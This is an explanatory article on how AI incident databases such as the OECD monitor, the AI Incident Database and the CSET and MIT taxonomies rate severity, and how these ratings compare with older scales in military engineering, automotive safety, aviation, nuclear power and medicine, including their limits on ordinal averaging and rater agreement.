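# Severity fields in AI incident databases and what they borrowed from engineering and medicine

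## What a severity field is and which databases have one

An AI incident database is a collection of records about events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Aviation authorities, environmental agencies and cybersecurity organisations kept similar collections first, with much the same aim of making failures less likely to recur. A typical record gives the date, the system, the company behind it and the people harmed. Some records also have a severity field, which rates how bad the harm was or could have been. Filling it in takes judgment, unlike entering a date, but the field lets researchers separate minor injuries from deaths without reading every news report in the collection.

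### A record and its severity value

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. One of its records, *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025), is based on news coverage of crashes involving Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas. Coded fields sort the event into fixed categories. The industry is "Mobility and autonomous vehicles", the affected groups are consumers and the general public, and the harm types are physical injury and economic or property harm. The severity field has the value "AI incident" because, according to a short machine-written rationale, the crashes led directly to property damage, which meets the OECD's criteria for harm.

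Another OECD record, *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Pilot in Austin Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), dates from four months earlier, when Tesla launched the service. News coverage at that point mentioned no accident or injury, and the record's severity value is "AI hazard".

These values don't grade harm as a reader might expect from a severity field. "AI incident" means that harm occurred, so a dented bumper and a bruised passenger would both come under it, though the OECD has proposed heavier classes for grave cases. The June record lists death among its harm types even though nobody had been harmed, because a hazard record lists harms that might happen. The October record, which covers harm that did occur, does not list death.

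### Who runs the databases, and which of them rate severity

An OECD expert group developed the OECD monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its events come from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. It also says that a language model fills in the severity field from three of the articles on each event. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles claim.

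The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors build records from news articles, court filings and other public documents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. The AIID's own editors do not rate severity. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists the fields they complete as title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, implicated systems and an optional note. Editors consider severity only when deciding whether to admit an event. They may admit a corrected court filing or a narrowly avoided collision, but not a chatbot outage that only annoys users.

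Outside groups can add their own ratings to the AIID through what its editors call taxonomies, which are extra sets of fields that a group defines and applies to existing incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, collects no incidents itself but has contributed two taxonomies. The first, which the AIID publishes as *CSETv0*, has a severity field with five levels from "negligible" to "critical". The second has no severity field. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, the 2023 CSET framework behind it, left severity to future versions.

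The MIT AI Incident Tracker also takes its incidents from the AIID. A company called Arcola AI built and runs the language-model pipeline that scores them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* describes a scale with 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so each incident receives a separate severity value for each category.

It is less clear whether two related projects have a severity field. The AIAAIC Repository, which *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes as an evolving open resource on AI incidents and controversies, probably has none. The evidence for this is thin, since it is only that Paeth and colleagues discuss the repository as a counterpart to the AIID and mention no such rating. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of a US nonprofit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability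 Alliance, catalogues weaknesses in AI systems. The tags and report types in its *Base Classes* cover the domain of risk, the stage of development and the strength of the evidence but not severity, though another part of its schema could include an optional severity score.

CSET and MIT both rated AIID records, so their ratings share any gaps in the AIID's coverage. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, English-language reporting and spectacular events to be overrepresented. Spectacular events are often severe, so the proportion of severe incidents in such a database may be a poor guide to the proportion in the world, and even a well-designed severity field cannot correct for that.

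### Severity, probability and risk

Severity is how bad a harm is. Probability is how likely it is. Risk combines the two, in the simplest case by multiplication:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 10 chance each year of doing $1,000 of damage, and a trading system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $5 million. The expected losses are $100 and $500 a year. The trading failure is 5,000 times as severe as the robot's but only five times as risky. If the trading failure's probability fell to 1 in 100,000, the robot would be the bigger risk, although neither failure's severity would have changed.

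An incident database can record how severe an event was, because it has already happened, but not how probable such an event was. That would require counting all the trips, queries or decisions in which nothing went wrong, and nobody reports those. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

Severity is easy to confuse with risk, especially when a record includes both. Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, is the developer's description of the tool behind the MIT tracker. The tool gives each incident severity scores and a risk class from the European Union's AI Act, such as "high-risk" or "minimal risk". The Act's classes depend on what a system is for, so they don't indicate how severe an incident was, and an incident involving a "high-risk" hiring tool can be trivial.

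### Harm that happened and harm that might have

The OECD's main distinction is between actual and potential harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm. Hazards include near misses, events in which harm was imminent but did not occur.

The AIID's editors define incidents differently, including "near harm" events provided that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built in. The AIID has a separate class, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. Paeth and colleagues give Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of near harm, which the AIID counts as an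 incident but the OECD's definitions would make a hazard if no one was harmed. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues planned to harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but the editors' guide of October 2026 still uses "issue".

Whether harm occurred is a separate question from how bad it was or would have been. CSET's first taxonomy has one field for whether the event was a near miss and another for severity, and the upper levels of the severity scale count both harm that occurred and harm that nearly did. An annotator can therefore rate a near miss as severe. In the two robotaxi records, a single value covers both questions, and it mostly shows whether harm occurred.

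### Why the levels cannot be averaged

The CSET and MIT scales are ordinal. Their levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, so level 4 is worse than level 2 without being twice as bad. Any other set of rising numbers would express the same order equally well, but changing the spacing between the numbers could change an average calculated from them.

The table compares two groups of three incidents rated on a five-level scale. Group A has two trivial incidents and one at the top level, and Group B has three at the middle level. The table gives each group's average with the usual numbering, then with the levels renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100. Someone might renumber them this way because they think mass deaths should count far more than a broken leg.

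| Group | Levels of the three incidents | Mean with levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean with levels 1, 2, 3, 10, 100 | Median level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lowest, lowest, highest | 2.3 | 34 | lowest |
| B | middle, middle, middle | 3 | 3 | middle |

Group B looks worse with the usual numbers, but group A looks more than ten times as bad with the other numbers, even though the incidents are the same. Both numberings are equally valid for an ordinal scale. A claim that average severity rose by 10% in a year likewise depends on the numbering.

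Renumbering the levels doesn't change which incident is the median, the middle one when they are sorted by severity, but here the median doesn't reflect the one disaster. Counting the incidents at each level is safer. However the levels are numbered, group A has one incident in three at the top level and group B has none. Multiplying a level by a probability to get a risk fails for the same reason as averaging. The robot example worked because dollars, unlike levels, are evenly spaced and start from zero.

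Mylius does not claim that a given level in one category of harm is equivalent to the same level in another. A 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm may therefore not be equally bad, so adding up an incident's scores across categories has no clear meaning.

### Inter-rater agreement

A severity value is of little use if it depends on who assigned it. Inter-rater agreement is how consistently independent raters rate the same incidents. The simplest measure is the percentage of incidents they rate identically.

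That percentage can flatter. Imagine two raters who each sort 100 incidents into 80 "low" and 20 "high" and who match on 80 of them. If each had dealt out the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the raters got beyond chance as a share of how far they could have got:

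κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, at least one rater chose "high" for 30 incidents, but both chose it for only 10. The raw 80% agreement came largely from easy cases at the low end of the scale. The same problem could affect the MIT tracker, where "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type. Most incidents cause only a few of the 13 kinds of harm, so two raters could match on most scores while disagreeing about the severity of the harms that occurred.

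On a five-level scale, two raters who are one level apart disagree less than two who are four levels apart. Weighted versions of kappa account for this, but whoever uses them has to decide how far apart the levels are, because the scale doesn't specify it.

Raters can assign different severity levels to the same incident. In July 2016, a security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The AI Incident Database has 27 reports attached to its entry, *Incident 51*. One newspaper reported a swollen foot and several scrapes, another reported a bruised leg, and some headlines were about a robot going rogue. CSET's own description, in an earlier copy of the database record, lists a scrape and minor swelling. Two careful raters could still disagree on whether a scrape is an injury or an inconvenience, and that disagreement may be enough to move the incident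 by one severity level.

CSET revised the definitions, examples and procedures several times while developing its second taxonomy, to reduce such differences between annotators. Paeth and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the CSET framework, report that this reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Annotators were especially uncertain about intangible harms, such as bias or rights violations, because it is often hard to know whether the harm occurred.

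One of the raters for the MIT tracker is a language model. After spot-checks, Mylius estimated that roughly 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two points is half the range of a five-level scale. MIT has since claimed that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. This claim is hard to assess without the figures, because two experts may not agree very well.

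Nor is agreement the same as accuracy. Raters who work from the same thin news story can all arrive at the same wrong answer.

### When a shared convention counts as borrowed

Engineers, aviation regulators and doctors all use scales that run from trivial to catastrophic, and such scales are much older than AI incident databases. Some of the AI scales may descend from them. A convention counts as a documented borrowing if the people who adopted it name the outside source, and as a resemblance if the wording is alike but nobody has named a source.

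The test applies to each convention separately. Paeth and colleagues write that the AIID was inspired by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known software flaw a standard identifier. This documents that the AIID borrowed the practice of cataloguing, but not severity ratings, which its editors do not assign. MIT states that its severity scale builds on CSET's taxonomy, so that borrowing is also documented. But the top level of MIT's scale is "catastrophic" and CSET's is "critical", so MIT did not get that word from CSET's scale. Engineers have long used both words in safety scales. CSET's published field definitions contain no reference to any such scale, so on that evidence the shared vocabulary is a resemblance rather than a documented borrowing.

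If a severity field resembles one used in safety engineering or medicine but cites no source, that does not prove it was developed independently. People trained in those disciplines pick up the vocabulary and may use it without thinking to cite anyone.

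## Before 2020: severity scales in engineering, aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The older severity scales that AI incident databases could have borrowed from serve two purposes. Engineers mostly rate hazards they foresee, so that they can focus on preventing the worst ones. Accident investigators and hospital staff rate events that have already happened, usually to decide what to report and study. An engineer therefore has to predict how a failure might harm someone, while a hospital pharmacist can look up what happened to the patient. The OECD surveyed standards of both kinds before it settled its own definitions.

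### Rating hazards before anyone gets hurt

The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, is one of the oldest standards with a severity scale. Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008) dates its first edition to July 1969. Contractors and government programme managers apply it to weapons, vehicles, software and other equipment, starting during development. The fifth revision, MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), has four severity categories, and category 1 is the worst.

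| Category | Death, injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
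| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A hazard falls into a category if it meets any one of the criteria in that category's row. The dollar limits rise tenfold at each step, but the injury criteria follow no such scale. The top category has no upper limit, so a fault that could kill one mechanic and one that could bring down a full transport plane are both rated catastrophic. The criteria also leave out discrimination, loss of privacy and most of the other harms that CSET calls intangible.

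Severity here means the size of a mishap's *potential* consequences. According to slides from a conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, the previous edition did not define severity. The definition matters to anyone who reuses the categories for past events, because the criteria describe what a hazard "could result in". A hazard that could kill someone is therefore catastrophic even if it never hurts anyone.

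Engineers then choose a probability level, from A ("frequent") to E ("improbable", which generally means less than one in a million). They look up the severity and probability in a table, which gives a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Suppose a robotic arm could crush a technician. The severity is catastrophic, and if such an accident is remote (level D), the risk is serious. A cage around the arm might make the accident improbable, which would lower the risk to medium. The risk from a catastrophic hazard cannot fall below medium unless the engineers eliminate the hazard, and training or protective equipment never counts as elimination. Using a table also means they don't have to multiply severity by probability, which isn't valid for ordinal levels.

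Before a system exposes people to a known hazard, an official with the right authority has to accept the risk, and if the risk is rated high or serious, a representative of the future users also has to agree. For catastrophic and critical hazards, whatever their probability, the Department of Defense advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard defines a mishap as an event involving actual death, injury, illness or damage, so near misses have no category of their own. A near miss is treated as evidence about a hazard and may lead engineers to revise the risk.

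The 2012 edition is still in use with one amendment, Change 1 (U.S. Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, link the amendment to a Pentagon plan for reducing harm to civilians and describe a review that found 62 gaps in the standard and could lead to a new edition, MIL-STD-882F. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force still cited Change 1 in its rules for one test complex. Those rules merge the medium and low risk levels into a single "low", so users of the same standard may mean different things by a low risk.

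In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team asks how each part of a product or step in a manufacturing process could fail, and scores the effect of each failure from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. In Anderson's (2001) teaching table from Louisiana Tech University, a level 3 failure annoys the customer, and a level 5 failure leads to a complaint and a need for service. Minor injury first appears at 7 and serious injury at 9, so much of the scale measures inconvenience. One common automotive version reserves 9 and 10 for failures that affect safe driving or break a government regulation, with 10 for those that give no warning, so a purely legal breach can score as high as a failure that kills someone.

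Traditionally, the team also scores how often the failure will occur and how hard it is to detect, both from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. Because the scores are only ordinal, multiplying them can rank a minor failure above a dangerous one. A brake fault with scores of 9, 2 and 3 gets 54, while a rattling door panel with 3, 6 and 4 gets 72. The newer "action priority" method instead uses a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

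A severity score also depends on which rating table the team uses. According to the VDA QMC's *Alignment of VDA and AIAG FMEA handbooks* (2018), suppliers that sold to both German and North American carmakers had to assess failures differently for each, because the two industries' tables did not match. The two sides published a joint handbook in 2019. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), the January 2021 revision of the American standard J1739, adopted some of the handbook's content, changed the severity criteria and introduced the action priority method. Severity scores of 7 from before and after the revision may therefore not be equivalent.

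ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, considers only injuries. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists four severity classes:

- S0: no injuries
- S1: light to moderate injuries
- S2: severe or life-threatening injuries that the victim will probably survive
- S3: fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that an annex to the standard bases these classes on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma specialists use to grade individual injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). Engineers may use other injury scales instead. In the annex's examples, a hazardous event belongs in S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury at grade 5 or 6. S2 requires the same chance of an injury at grade 3 or above, and S1 requires the same chance of any injury.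 The severity class therefore depends partly on the probability of injury once the event has occurred, which engineers can estimate from crash data.

The carmaker's engineers assign the class early in development. They combine it with exposure (how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation) and controllability (how easily the driver could prevent the harm), according to slides from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. D brings the strictest development and testing requirements, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Electronic Design gives the example of a failure that could cause life-threatening injuries but gets only a B, in a situation of medium probability that drivers can normally control. As in MIL-STD-882, a severe hazard can end up with a moderate overall rating, so anyone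 looking for the severity needs the S class rather than the final letter.

Near misses have no class in ISO 26262 either, and some dangerous events fall outside the standard. The U.S. Department of Transportation compared the first edition, published in 2011, with the military standard MIL-STD-882E and found that ISO 26262 limits hazards to the effects of malfunctions. The military definition also covers unsafe interactions between parts that all work as intended. The ISO definition would exclude some events in AI incident databases, since an AI system can harm someone while working as designed. The current edition for hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due for revision.

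### Sorting past events into legal classes

Aviation law distinguishes accidents from incidents mainly by outcome. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, on which countries base their own rules, defines an accident as an event in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safe operation. The annex sets exact thresholds for injuries, and US regulations closely match them. An injury is fatal if the person dies within 30 days of the accident. Serious injuries include those that keep someone in hospital for more than 48 hours and most broken bones, but not simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose.

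Annex 13 also has a class for near misses, the "serious incident", in which an accident was highly probable. It differs from an accident only in the result. The higher class doesn't always contain the more dangerous event, since two full airliners missing each other on a runway by a few metres is a serious incident, while turbulence that breaks one passenger's ankle is an accident. The term can also confuse readers from other fields, where a "serious incident" is usually one that involves grave harm.

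In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain incidents, such as a fire in flight. Investigators then look for the causes, and they can start without a severity level finer than "accident" or "incident". Aircraft designers use a finer scale, with five levels from "no effect" to "catastrophic", but they apply it to failures they foresee.

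Medical-device law also sorts events into classes. Manufacturers must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or a serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it recurred. The FDA's public database accordingly labels most reports as death, injury or malfunction. Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action.

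The malfunction class includes near misses, but also failures that endangered nobody. If a heart monitor fails on a test bench, its maker may have to report it because the next failure could happen at a bedside. The three labels also don't form a clean scale, because "death" and "injury" describe what happened to a patient, while "malfunction" describes what the device did. A malfunction report can involve anything from a trivial fault to one that could kill many people.

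The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts actual and potential harm in the same class. A serious incident is one that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer first judges whether an incident is serious. As adopted, the regulation allowed up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it involved a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two if it involved a public health threat. The broad definition helps regulators learn about dangerous devices before they kill anyone, but researchers can't tell from the number of serious incidents how many people were harmed.

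### Grading past events from minor to severe

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) separates incidents from accidents and grades the severity of each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who designed it. The experts first met in 1989, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009) dates the scale to 1990 and states that its aim is to communicate the safety significance of events. The OECD also runs an AI monitor, but this is not evidence that the monitor borrowed anything from INES.

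Level 0 is for deviations with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, called "anomaly", "incident" and "serious incident", and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, from one with local consequences to a "major accident". Raters consider the effect on people and the environment, the damage to barriers and controls inside the facility, and the loss of defence in depth, meaning the layers of safeguards that should prevent an accident. The event gets the highest level it reaches on any of these three criteria.

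This lets the scale cover near misses. An event that harmed nobody but disabled several safeguards can reach level 3, the highest rating under the defence-in-depth criterion. Damage inside a plant can be rated higher. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is a level 5 because it badly damaged the reactor core, although little radiation escaped.

Unlike the levels of most severity scales, INES levels have a stated spacing. Each is about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. Taken literally, this makes one level 5 accident as severe as 100 level 3 incidents. Averaging the level numbers would still be misleading, because the number rises by only one when severity rises about tenfold.

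The spacing between levels is approximate, since nobody can measure the severity of a nuclear accident as directly as the size of an earthquake. Ratings also change as information comes in. Japanese authorities first gave the Fukushima accident of March 2011 a provisional 4, then raised it to 5, and to 7 a month after the earthquake. Chernobyl has the same rating, although the authorities estimated at the time that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. The factor of ten doesn't apply at the top because the scale has no level 8.

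More than 60 national officers represent their countries in meetings on INES. Countries use the rating mostly to inform other governments and the public. The NRC has committed to send the IAEA a rating for US events that are at level 2 or above or that attract international interest, but it doesn't require plant operators to use the scale. The current manual is the 2008 edition, which the IAEA published in 2009.

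Hospitals record close calls in more detail. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body, saw the need for a standard classification in 1996. Its current index has nine categories (NCC MERP, 2022).

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | No error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
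| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm needed treatment | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | Error, harm |
| G | The patient suffered permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | Error, harm |
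| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death | Error, death |

Hospital staff assign a category after the event. A flowchart from NCC MERP (2001) guides them with questions such as whether an error occurred, whether it reached the patient and whether the harm was temporary. Most of these are easier to answer than whether harm was "moderate" or "severe". Harm includes impairment of emotional or psychological function as well as physical injury, so it covers more than the injury columns of the engineering scales. NCC MERP intends the category for consistent tracking, and it triggers no legal duty. A national error-reporting programme uses it in its database.

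The order of the letters is debatable near the top of the scale. A patient who is resuscitated and recovers fully is an H, while one who permanently loses a kidney may be only a G, though many people would prefer the first outcome. In the circular chart that the council introduced in 2001, death was green and "no error" was red. NCC MERP made death red in 2022.

A larger limitation is that an error's rating depends on luck as well as danger. If a nurse notices a tenfold overdose before giving it, the error is a B even if the dose would have killed the patient. Some researchers have worked around this by rating potential harm instead of actual outcomes. For *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of intravenous feeding, three senior neonatologists rated each prescribing error as though it had reached the patient, which ruled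 out categories A and B. Each error received the category that at least two of the three chose, and errors without a majority were left out of the main analysis. Both kinds of rating use the same letters, so a reader who doesn't know whether the raters judged actual or potential harm could easily confuse them.

Cancer trials grade adverse events using the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. The grades are 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe), 4 (life-threatening) and 5 (death). The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) defines them separately for each type of event. In the previous version, for example, anaemia became grade 2 when haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre and grade 3 when it fell below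 8. Dennis and Fawcett (2026), in *CTCAE v6.0*, note that software often works out the grades for laboratory results.

Trial physicians document adverse events and their grades, as the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting* explains. Protocols often require physicians to lower the dose or stop treatment at grade 3 or 4. Near misses get no grade because they produce no symptom or abnormal result to rate.

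Drug regulators distinguish a *severe* event from a *serious* one. Severity is the event's intensity, which the grade expresses. An event is serious if it causes death, endangers life, leads to hospital admission or has one of a few other outcomes, and its seriousness determines how quickly the trial's sponsor must report it. A headache can be severe without being serious. An AI database that used the words interchangeably would confuse how bad a harm was with whether somebody has a duty to report it.

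When version 6.0 came out in July 2025, the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs* (2025) cleared it for immediate use in most studies but not yet in some of the institute's own trials. The institute expects to release version 7.0 between 2027 and 2030.

### How well medical raters agree

Medical researchers have tested how well raters agree on severity. In one test, reported in *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, four reviewers practised on some cases and then independently coded 141 adverse occurrences in 53 patients. Their numerical severity scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.79), meaning that roughly 74% of the variation in scores came from real differences between events and the rest from the raters and chance.

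The reviewers also used a severity scale associated with the main US hospital accreditor, and their agreement on it was only moderate by weighted kappa. *Validation of a Drug-Related Problem Classification System* lists the labels researchers often use, in which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Agreement across all 18 error types was only fair, which suggests that the reviewers found it easier to agree on severity than on the type of error. The results don't show that the numerical score was the better severity scale, because kappa and the intraclass correlation are different statistics.

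Unlike people who rate AI incidents, those reviewers had trained together, and all their cases came from one branch of surgery. A rater of AI incidents may go from a car crash to a false arrest to a leak of private messages, often with only a few news stories to work from. An intraclass correlation of 0.74 would be a good result under those conditions.

The wording of a scale can cause raters to disagree. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers invited all 550 contacts in the user database of MEDMARX, a US error-reporting system, to sort 27 scenarios with the NCC MERP index. Participants were randomly assigned the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computerised flowchart, so the study could show whether a decision aid makes ratings more consistent. The researchers also recognised that participants might see some of the nine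 categories as substantially the same. Extra levels add little to a scale if raters can't tell them apart, even though they make it look more precise.

Training helps raters agree, and some researchers require it before anyone rates alone. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of children's prescriptions, three pharmacists rated the same patient records and met to discuss their differences. Before collecting data independently, the others had to show good agreement with the most experienced pharmacist. The lowest kappa for potential severity was 0.76, and in a second round a year later it was 1.0. These figures come from a small, well-trained team, so they are weaker evidence of how consistently thousands of hospital staff would use the same scale without meeting one another.

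The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) describes the CTCAE as useful and widely used but says that nobody has validated it. Grades based on laboratory thresholds are hard to dispute, but grades for symptoms such as pain and nausea depend on what the patient tells the doctor and what the doctor writes down. Slides from the National Academies cite a 2011 study that found low reliability when investigators report patients' symptoms. According to the slides, information can be lost when a clinician interprets the symptom and again when a data manager converts the notes into standard terms. The National Cancer Institute paid to develop one remedy, a questionnaire on which patients report their own symptoms.

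## 2020–2021: the AI Incident Database and CSET's first severity scale

The AI Incident Database (AIID) borrowed aviation's practice of collecting failures in one place, but not its ways of grading them. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, gave each incident a number and a date and left judgments about severity to outside groups. CSET published the first such judgments in July 2021, using a five-level scale, and named no source for the scale.

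### What the AIID took from aviation

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, as he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). A few researchers, lawyers and consultants were then keeping their own lists of AI failures in Google Docs and on the code-sharing site GitHub. The lists were hard to search, and each reflected one person's view of what counted as a failure. Several of these people gave their material to the new database, as did Zachary Arnold and three colleagues at CSET, according to Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, sponsored the project and opened it to the public in November 2020. *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gave an early count of 1,174 articles about 77 incidents.

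In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021, first posted as a preprint in 2020), McGregor argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the AI industry had no shared record of them. Aviation had such a record, and deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. He attributed the safety of air travel partly to analysing and archiving past accidents. He also took inspiration from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) in computer security.

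McGregor knew that aviation databases record severity. One of his figures shows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) database, and the caption lists severity among its searchable attributes, along with location, weather and phase of flight. The AIID's list was shorter: title, source, author, submitter, publication date, incident date and incident number. McGregor described these as objective facts and left "subjective" classifications to taxonomies.

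He also did not adopt aviation's distinction between accidents and incidents. In his example, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them first. The AIID has only incidents, which he defined as situations in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm". Both fires would count as incidents, so a reader would have to open the reports to find out whether anyone was burned.

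Computer security offers a closer precedent for this arrangement. CVE entries identify software flaws, and a separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates their severity. McGregor cited the scoring system as an example of what others can build on shared identifiers, and he criticised the existing lists of AI failures for lacking CVE's extensibility. The AIID's numbering and extensibility are therefore documented as ideas it took from CVE. It plausibly left out a severity field for the same reason, but McGregor didn't say so.

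McGregor also avoided a single official rating because the Partnership on AI's board includes both companies and civil society groups, and he wrote that members' viewpoints were often diametrically opposed. He let each organisation run its own taxonomy without having to agree with anyone else's. AI systems also fail in more varied settings than aircraft do. In one early AIID record, software translated "good morning" in a social media post as "attack them", and the user was arrested as a result. Aviation's criteria, such as structural damage to the aircraft, don't help rate the severity of that incident.

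Without a severity field, the database was slower to use for some of McGregor's intended users. One of his examples is a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" returned 40 reports, and the officer would have had to read them to discover that one mistranslation had led to someone's arrest.

The nearest substitute for a severity rating was the number of reports about an incident. McGregor expected the most-reported incidents to be "more damaging, more sensational, or both", so a high count did not necessarily indicate serious harm. The AI Incident Database has 25 reports for *Incident 4*, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, while it has 27 for an incident in which a security robot left a toddler in Palo Alto with a scrape and some swelling.

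Other accounts of the AIID's origins also point to the practice of collecting failures, not to a severity scale. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes aviation as the inspiration for the goal of improving safety through incident reporting. The AIID's *About* page gives two transport precedents, the Federal Aviation Administration and a US record of fatal road crashes called FARS. In his 2026 notes, McGregor adds nuclear power to the industries that learn from their failures, but he doesn't mention INES, the nuclear severity scale. The founding paper also lists a medical database run by the Food and Drug Administration, but McGregor singles out only aviation and computer security as inspirations.

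### CSET's five levels

On 8 July 2021, McGregor announced CSET's taxonomy, the first complete one on the AIID, in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. He credited it to Arnold, Helen Toner, two others and himself, along with "a revolving group of Georgetown students" who filled in the fields. He presented it as CSET's view of the incidents, not the AIID's, and invited other groups to write their own taxonomies.

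One of the taxonomy's 28 fields, "overall severity of harm", records a single level for each incident. The table condenses the definitions published by the AI Incident Database.

| Level | Harm to people | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience, easily remedied | Minor expense, easily remedied |
| Minor | No criterion | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
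| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | Material effects on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of a small number of people | Significant disruption of those interests or of civil liberties, on at least a regional or national scale |
| Critical | Many deaths | Serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests on a national or global scale |

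From "minor" upwards, each criterion also covers harm that nearly occurred.

An incident needs to meet only one criterion, so the same level can cover very different harms. "Severe" could mean that a car killed one pedestrian, that a trading system disrupted finances across a region or that a surveillance system disrupted civil liberties across a country. The arrest over the mistranslated post would probably be rated moderate, the same level as a broken arm. Putting such harms on the same level is a value judgment, and CSET gives no reasons for it in its definitions. Another field records the type of harm, so researchers can at least separate injuries from financial losses.

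The definitions also include no rule for rating an incident that does several kinds of harm at once. The natural reading is that the highest applicable level should be used, which is an explicit rule in the nuclear scale.

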